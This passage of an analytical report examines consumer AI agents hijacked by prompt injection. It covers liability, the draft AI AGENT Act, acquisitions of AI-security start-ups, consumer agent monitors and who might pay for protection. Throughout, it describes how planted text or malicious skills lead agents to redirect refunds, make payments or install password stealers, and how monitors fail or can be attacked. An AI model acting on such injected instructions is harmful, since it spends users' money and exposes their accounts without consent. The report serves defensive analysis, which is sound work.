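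Users are in the strongest position when a thief steals a session cookie and makes the payment directly, because they haven't given anyone the right to use the cookie. But the bank or shop may have the same records as if the user's agent had paid, so users could have trouble proving that the thief made the payment.

A user might instead try to recover the money from the agent provider. The Ninth Circuit expressly declined to decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for its agent's actions. A user could argue that the provider was negligent because it knew about injection and let the agent pay without asking the user. The provider could point to its warnings, such as Anthropic's advice against using the Claude Cowork browser for financial accounts.

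### The AI AGENT Act

*AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a June 2026 discussion draft from Sen. Mark Warner's office, defines a "custodial user agent" as software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large online platform in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". This is narrower than a custodial agent in general, because many agents get a whole logged-in session with no documented limits. A platform is large if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in at least one month of the past year, so the rules would cover Amazon but not a small shoe shop.

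The draft would give users the right to appoint an agent to shop, manage content and change settings for them. Large platforms would have to provide interfaces for these agents on fair terms. If a platform connects its own agent to its services, it would have to offer competitors equivalent access. Amazon could therefore have to give Perplexity's agent access equivalent to that of its own agent, Rufus.

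Under the draft AI AGENT Act, an agent provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, before its agents could use the interfaces. The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* from Sen. Mark Warner's office says this is meant to keep out malicious apps that pose as helpful software, and cites the app behind the Cambridge Analytica scandal. But the FTC could let providers register by vouching for themselves, and it or a certification body would then have up to 180 days to evaluate them. The draft doesn't clearly bar a provider's agents from using the interfaces until that evaluation is finished.

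The definition of a provider includes people who run an agent only for themselves. Someone using OpenClaw at home would apparently have to register with the FTC before connecting it to Amazon through the new interface.

**Certification.** The FTC could recognise independent bodies that publish standards for agents and periodically check compliance. Certification would create a "rebuttable presumption" that an agent meets its legal duties, which evidence of a violation could overturn. No certifier could get most of its revenue from a single agent provider or large platform, but it could still get all of it from five providers. A model update could make a certificate out of date.

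The section-by-section summary calls the agent's obligations "fiduciary-like". A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must put another person's interests first. The draft imposes a duty of loyalty, which bars the agent from benefiting itself at the user's expense or acting against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. The draft also imposes a duty of care, measured by what an ordinarily prudent person would do in a similar position.

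The duty of loyalty would cover a provider telling its agent to favour an advertiser's worse product, which injection detectors can't. Under the summary, providers could still use affiliate links, which pay them when a user buys something, as long as the agent doesn't put the links ahead of the user's interests. Providers couldn't use the data for advertising or avoid the duties through their terms of service.

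The duties are harder to apply to a hijacking. An agent must not act in a way that will cause "any reasonably foreseeable harm", and almost every hijacking is foreseeable in a general sense, because providers know that injection sometimes works. But the provider only has to maintain "reasonable measures" to ensure compliance. Violations by its agents count against it for enforcement when they form "a pattern or practice", so one stolen refund might not be enough.

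The agent would have to record its actions in real time and give the records to the user on request. These records could help a user show a bank that the agent opened a suspicious email just before it sent money. The requirement would not cover records the user has told the agent to delete, so an attacker who can imitate the user's instructions could have the evidence erased.

The draft wouldn't directly settle who pays for a hijacked purchase. The FTC would enforce it, and each affected user would count as a separate violation when fines are calculated. The section-by-section summary mentions no right for users to sue. The draft would require the FTC to propose ways to prevent harm from agents' fraud, misuse or mistakes, but only harm to businesses and the government.

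### When could a platform refuse an agent?

A platform could refuse an agent whose provider hasn't registered, whose user has withdrawn permission, or which "repeatedly" facilitates fraud. It could also refuse one that fails its security or privacy standards. That process would work like this:

1. The platform sets standards that are reasonably necessary to address a threat, and files them with the FTC, which publishes them.
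2. If it refuses an agent under those standards, it reports the reason to the FTC and tells the provider what the agent failed.
3. The provider gets 14 calendar days to fix the problem. The platform may keep the agent out during this time.
4. The provider can appeal to the FTC, which may grant access if the refusal was arbitrary, capricious or unsupported by the information the platform submitted.

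The 14 days are in brackets in the June draft, which usually means the drafters haven't settled the number. Under this process, Amazon could plausibly require Muse to identify itself, and Meta could comply within 14 days. A rule that agents must display Amazon's recommendations would be hard to justify as a security measure.

On 21 July, Senator Warner's office announced that he was introducing the Act (*Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda*, 2026). The announcement describes access for trusted agents, a duty to act in users' best interests, privacy and cybersecurity standards, and an FTC registry. It doesn't mention independent certification, action records or a period to fix problems, so we can safely attribute those details only to the June draft, and the later version may differ. The Act doesn't appear to have become law as of early December 2026.

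One objection is that the technology the Act needs isn't ready. The June draft gives the National Institute of Standards and Technology 180 days to identify or develop standards for limited permissions, proof of an agent's identity, real-time withdrawal of access and auditable records. Parts of this technology exist, but no widely used consumer system combines them. Platforms would have to provide interface documentation to developers of competing agents within 120 days, 60 days before the standards are due. A rushed interface could give attackers a new way into millions of accounts.

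The other main objection is that platforms could use security as a pretext to exclude competitors. They would write the standards themselves, and a provider would find it hard to prove that a platform's decision was "arbitrary" when injection is a real danger and nobody can guarantee an agent against it. The draft also sets no deadline for the FTC to decide an appeal, so a shopping agent that loses access to Amazon in November could win its appeal but still miss the Christmas shopping season.

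Publishing the standards would at least let outsiders compare them with how the platform treats its own agent. If Amazon demanded a defence against injection that Rufus lacked, Meta could show the FTC that difference. Removing the security exception would be worse. A platform that knew attackers could hijack an agent would have to keep admitting it until the FTC removed the provider from the register or the agent had facilitated fraud more than once.

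## Who sells protection, and who pays for it?

People have a reason to pay for protection if they may bear the loss when someone hijacks their agent. But most companies that protect AI systems sell to businesses, and the largest sums have gone into buying start-ups that also sell to businesses.

### The rush to buy start-ups

By autumn 2025, eight security vendors had spent more than $2 billion in 18 months on start-ups that protect companies' AI, according to Forrester's *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*. The prices Forrester lists, several of them estimates, add up to about $2.5 billion. This table includes four of those deals and two from 2026.

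| Buyer | Company bought | Its business | Date | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | Security for companies' AI systems | Completed 22 July 2025 | $634.5 million, disclosed |
| F5 | CalypsoAI | Filters around AI models | Announced 11 September 2025 | $180 million, disclosed |
| Check Point | Lakera | Filters for models and agents | Announced 16 September 2025 | About $300 million, estimated |
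| CrowdStrike | Pangea | Detecting attacks on AI | Announced 16 September 2025 | $260 million, Forrester's figure |
| OpenAI | Promptfoo | Security tests for AI | Announced 9 March 2026 | Undisclosed |
| Cyera | Oasis Security | Controlling the logins that software and agents use | Announced 28 July 2026, completed in September | $1 billion, disclosed on completion |

The figure for Protect AI is the most reliable because Palo Alto Networks published it in its annual report. Palo Alto Networks valued Protect AI's technology at only $70 million and recorded another $515.8 million as goodwill, mainly for the staff and the expected benefits of combining the two companies' products. F5 also disclosed what it paid for CalypsoAI, in an announcement that SMEStreet published as *F5 to Acquire CalypsoAI to Bring Advanced AI Guardrails to Large Enterprises*. The price was more than four times what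 CalypsoAI had raised from investors, according to SiliconANGLE's *F5 acquires AI security provider CalypsoAI for $180M* (2025).

Check Point (2025) presented its agreement to acquire Lakera as a way to offer companies complete AI security. Ynet's *Check Point acquires Lakera for $300 million to bolster AI security features* estimates the price and notes that the companies didn't disclose it. CrowdStrike (2025) announced its deal to acquire Pangea on the same day as Check Point's announcement, and listed it as completed in its results for the quarter to 31 October.

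Cyera and Oasis Security at first disclosed no terms for Cyera's acquisition of Oasis. SiliconANGLE's *Cyera to buy nonhuman identity startup Oasis Security for a reported $1B* (2026) cited Israeli press reports that Cyera would pay roughly $700 million in cash and the rest in shares. When the deal closed, Cyera valued it at $1 billion. SecurityWeek (2026) ranked it as the second-largest security deal of the year up to July. The price was 50 to 100 times Oasis's estimated annual recurring revenue, according to Security Buzz's *Cyera Adds Oasis Security for $1B*, which implies revenue of $10 million to $20 million. Cyera was still unprofitable, so its investors are in effect betting that companies will soon run very large numbers of agents.

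Some larger deals also involve agents, but their prices are weak evidence of demand for agent security. In July 2025, Palo Alto Networks agreed to buy CyberArk, which manages companies' logins, for about $25 billion. Palo Alto's chief executive later explained the purchase by pointing to the prospect of agents logging in "at machine speed", according to The National CIO Review's *Palo Alto Networks Advances Unified Security Platform in Fiscal Q2*, but CyberArk had a large business before anyone used such agents. The same goes for Securiti AI, a data security company that Veeam agreed to buy for about $1.73 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Insight-Owned Veeam to Acquire Securiti AI for $1.7 Billion* (2025).

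Security companies continued to buy specialist firms in 2026. On 14 April, Palo Alto Networks completed its purchase of Koi, which secures coding agents and similar tools on employees' computers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (2026) reported an unconfirmed price of over $400 million. In July, Okta agreed to buy Permiso, which detects misuse of human and agent logins (Okta, 2026).

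Even a nine-figure acquisition price doesn't show a home user how well a product stops attacks. In the AgentShield benchmark, Lakera's detector blocked many harmless requests, and a model from Protect AI scored low. The benchmark has faults, though, and each result covers only one component of what the buyer acquired.

Under OpenAI's ownership, Promptfoo can't test OpenAI's models as an outsider, as it did with GPT-5.2, so everyone else loses an outside tester. OpenAI (2026) plans to keep developing Promptfoo's open-source tools, which anyone can run, and to build its technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for companies to create and manage agents. OpenAI could use the same tests on its consumer agents, though its announcement discusses only business customers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) confirms that the deal's terms weren't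 disclosed.

New products are aimed at the same customers. SecurityWeek's *RSAC 2026 Conference Announcements Summary (Day 1)* (2026), a digest from the industry's big annual conference, lists many vendors offering to find, register and restrict the agents inside a company. A few of the tools could help a technically skilled person at home. Cisco released DefenseClaw, an open-source framework that scans and isolates an agent's skills. Nvidia described an early version of OpenShell, which enforces limits from outside the agent and is meant for long-running agents such as OpenClaw.

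### What home users can get

Gen started with free tools. In February 2026 it opened the Agent Trust Hub, where users can scan an OpenClaw skill by entering its web address or choose one Gen has already vetted. Gen also suggests telling the agent to check every skill there before installing it, but the agent may lose that instruction, as Summer Yue's agent lost hers.

In April, Gen added its action monitor to Norton 360. A month later, it announced that the monitor would also check skills and plugins before use, look for injected instructions, and scan the code and files that an agent reads or creates. Norton 360 customers pay nothing extra for this during the test period, but Norton warns that which plans are eligible may change afterwards.

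The subscription isn't expensive. Norton's Puerto Rico store page, *AI Scam Protection*, lists the Standard plan at $29.99 for the first year and $39.99 a year after. The review site All About Cookies gives higher first-year prices, from $39.99 for Standard to $99.99 for a plan that includes LifeLock, Gen's identity-protection service.

Demand for agent protection is much harder to measure. Gen had 81 million paying customers in mid-2026 and took in $1.34 billion in a quarter, according to Quartr's *Gen Digital (GEN) Q1 2027 earnings summary* (2026), but those figures cover the whole company, including its personal finance services. In February, Gen said it had seen "thousands" of its own customers running OpenClaw. Even 10,000 would be about one in 8,000 of its paying customers. OpenClaw was new then, so the number has probably grown. Gen didn't say in its April and May announcements how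 many people had switched the protection on.

Norton calls itself the first consumer security brand to offer such a product. Avast sells protection built on the same engine, but Gen owns both brands. F-Secure, an independent competitor, had people working on AMTSO's testing guidelines, so Gen may not be the only seller for long.

Password managers protect the password but not the account once the agent has logged in. Their makers also have to defend the vault against the agent, as 1Password found.

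Identity-protection services mostly help after a theft. Norton sells a plan with LifeLock that includes credit alerts and up to $25,000 in reimbursement for stolen funds. The policy's wording determines whether a $900 order by a hijacked agent would count as stolen funds. The insurer, like a bank, could ask whether the customer had authorised the agent to spend the money.

### When is a subscription worth the money?

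Suppose that *q* is the chance that an attack would succeed against a user in a given year, *L* is the loss the user would have to bear, and *r* is the share of such attacks that a product prevents. On average, the product saves the user

*q* × *r* × *L*

a year. If a theft costs $900 and the product prevents 80% of thefts, that comes to $720 × *q*. A protection product that added $10 a year to the user's bill would therefore pay for itself only if *q* were above 1.4%, or one user in 72.

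Nobody has measured *q*, but 1.4% looks too high for late 2026. At that rate, a million users of an agent would suffer about 14,000 thefts a year, and there appears to be no publicly documented case of a consumer losing money this way. If a bank refunds the $900, preventing the theft saves the user only some time and worry.

The calculation leaves out losses that have no price, such as a stranger reading private emails, and dangers other than injection. Malicious OpenClaw skills have already installed password stealers, so someone who tries many skills has a better reason to pay for protection than someone whose agent only compares shoe prices.

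### Four possible payers

The agent provider, the platform or bank, or an insurer could pay for protection instead of the user, since each would benefit from fewer attacks.

| Payer | Gain from fewer attacks | View of the agent's actions | Ability to judge a product |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Fewer losses that nobody refunds, and less trouble | Whatever appears on screen or in a log | Poor |
| Agent provider | Happier customers and fewer lawsuits | Nearly complete | Good, but it is judging its own work |
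| Platform or bank | Fewer refunds and disputes | Only what happens on its own service | Good, if it knows which customers use which product |
| Insurer | Fewer claims | Little until somebody makes a claim | Good, after many claims |

**The agent provider** is in the best position to protect the agent, because it controls what reaches the model and can spread the cost over every user. But the stolen money isn't the provider's. If an attacker turns a $90 refund into a gift card, the provider may lose an annoyed customer, or nothing if the customer blames the shop. Extra confirmation requests can drive customers away immediately, since people may prefer a rival agent that asks less often. If the provider had to refund the $90, it would have a reason to spend on security until another dollar saved less than a dollar in refunds. Without that obligation, it will spend what seems justified to protect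 its reputation and avoid lawsuits.

Business customers can make security a condition of a large contract, which may also help consumers because consumer agents often run on the same models. Consumers would benefit from a model that better resists attacks, though perhaps not from controls that only a company's administrator can switch on.

**A US bank** has to refund many unauthorised payments, so it saves money when a product prevents one. It also has records from many customers. If it knew which of them used a product, it could compare how often users and non-users were defrauded, which no single user can do. That comparison could mislead, because people who install protection may also be more cautious in other ways. A bank has little reason to pay to prevent losses that fall on someone else, such as the refund that became a gift card. The shop in that case does have a reason, but banning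 agents altogether, as Amazon did with Muse, is cheaper.

An insurer has the most direct interest in preventing theft because it pays the resulting claims. It could charge lower premiums to customers with better protection, as car insurers do for cars with alarms. But it would have to set those premiums without knowing how often attacks succeed, and the claims may all come at once.

Suppose an insurer covers 100,000 users, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $900 in a year. If the thefts are unrelated, it will pay out about $90,000 a year and rarely more than $110,000. But a single email may work on every agent that runs on the same model. With a 1% chance each year of an attack that takes $900 from each of 10,000 users, the average cost is still $90,000 a year, but the insurer owes $9 million in the year of the attack. It could cap its payments or exclude mass attacks, but customers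 would then lack cover for one of the more plausible disasters. Insured users might also become more willing to let their agents act without asking.

### What buyers can't observe

Customers notice a product's price, its speed and how often it interrupts them, but not the attacks it misses, especially if the result looks like an ordinary purchase. A vendor can therefore please its customers by interrupting them less, even if that means detecting fewer attacks.

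Suppose one vendor spends $8 a year per customer on researchers who study new attacks, and another spends $1 and relies on an old list of rules. If customers can't tell the products apart, most will buy the cheaper one, and the careful vendor has to cut its research or lose money. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the American slang for a bad used car.

Awards may not help buyers judge these products. Norton's page about its agent protection displays an AV-Comparatives award for 2025, before the product existed, and an AV-TEST award for "Top Rated Product" in 2026. Both laboratories test antivirus software, and neither appears to have published a comparison of products that protect agents, though a customer who glances at the page could easily assume they had.

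Companies have some of the same difficulty, although they employ people who can question vendors. Deliverance AI sells banks a system for controlling their agents. *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Mick McNeil: "No vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection." When asked what had triggered a stop or a human approval in a live deployment, McNeil said the company doesn't discuss individual customers' operations. That answer is normal in the security business, but it leaves the next buyer with only the vendor's word for how the product performs in use.

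When a safety check stops working, Deliverance's platform blocks the request, whereas Gen's engine lets the agent carry on. Unlike a home user, a bank can have staff on hand to deal with blocked requests. But Gen's customers would have to read a technical document to learn that the agent carries on when a check fails.

Published tests would help the most, provided that buyers see them and the tests include new attacks. A vendor could also promise to reimburse thefts that its product fails to stop. This promise would cost more to keep if the product were bad, so buyers could learn something about the product from the vendor's willingness to make it. The vendor and the customer would still have to agree on whether an attacker or the agent's own mistake had caused the order.

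### Access to other companies' agents

Gen could build its monitor for Claude Code, Cursor and OpenClaw because these products let an outside program check an action before it happens. If a provider doesn't allow this, a security vendor has to work from the web page's text, the network addresses or the files on the user's computer.

A provider could also remove the connection in an update, or add its own monitor at no charge. Anthropic already runs a classifier on Claude Code's actions by default, so a Norton customer who uses Claude Code may have two monitors. There is no published figure for how many attacks the second one stops that the first one missed.

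Free protection doesn't always drive out paid protection. Windows has included antivirus software for years, and Gen still has 81 million paying customers, although many of them are also paying for a VPN, identity protection or similar services. But antivirus companies could install their software deep inside Windows, and they have no comparable access to an agent that runs on Google's or OpenAI's servers.

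Providers have a legitimate security reason to exclude outside monitors. Forever Security took control of several AI assistants through the one web page each of them trusted, and a connection for monitors would give attackers another trusted way in. A provider that wants to sell its own protection also has a commercial reason to refuse that connection. Providers could compromise by letting an approved vendor see and veto an action but not start one. An attacker who broke into the vendor could then read about the shoe return and block it, but couldn't redirect the refund.

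### The monitor as a target

A monitor that judges whole sequences of actions needs a record of what the agent read and did, which may include the user's emails, orders and home address. A vendor that stored these records for millions of customers would be a far more attractive target for attackers than any one mailbox.

Security companies' products have flaws too. In a banner on its page announcing the Lakera deal, Check Point has urged customers to protect themselves against a login bypass in its VPN, a product companies use to keep strangers out of their networks.

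A vendor can reduce the danger by checking the agent's actions on the user's device and keeping its records there, which is mostly how Gen's engine works. But this limits the analysis to what a home computer can run. A vendor that sends whole sessions to its own servers can use larger models and compare sessions from many customers, but the user has to trust one more company with their mail.

### Independent vendors or built-in security?

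The main argument for built-in security is that only the provider can train the model to resist planted text or keep that text away from the part of the agent that makes decisions. Those changes also reach people who would never buy a security product. In Chen and colleagues' tests, using a more resistant model helped more than placing a detector in front of a weaker one, which suggests that money spent on securing the agent itself will often achieve more than money spent on external defenses.

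One argument for independent vendors is that a provider's interests can conflict with its users'. A provider that earns money from advertisers, for example, is unlikely to build a monitor that warns users when its agent favours an advertiser. Providers have also been slow to deal with security findings from outsiders, as Perplexity was with findings from Brave and LayerX. An outside company can publish such findings, although it often has a competing product to promote.

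An outside vendor can also protect several agents at once, for example for someone who uses ChatGPT for shopping and OpenClaw for email. When one customer reports a malicious skill, the vendor can block it for all its customers. Two detectors from different companies are also less likely to make the same mistakes, at least if they don't rely on the same model.

For home users, it therefore makes sense for an outside vendor to do the jobs that don't require access to the provider's model. It can scan skills before anyone installs them and catch the ones that download password stealers. It can test agents and publish the results. It can also keep its own record of the agent's actions that neither the provider nor a hijacked agent can alter.
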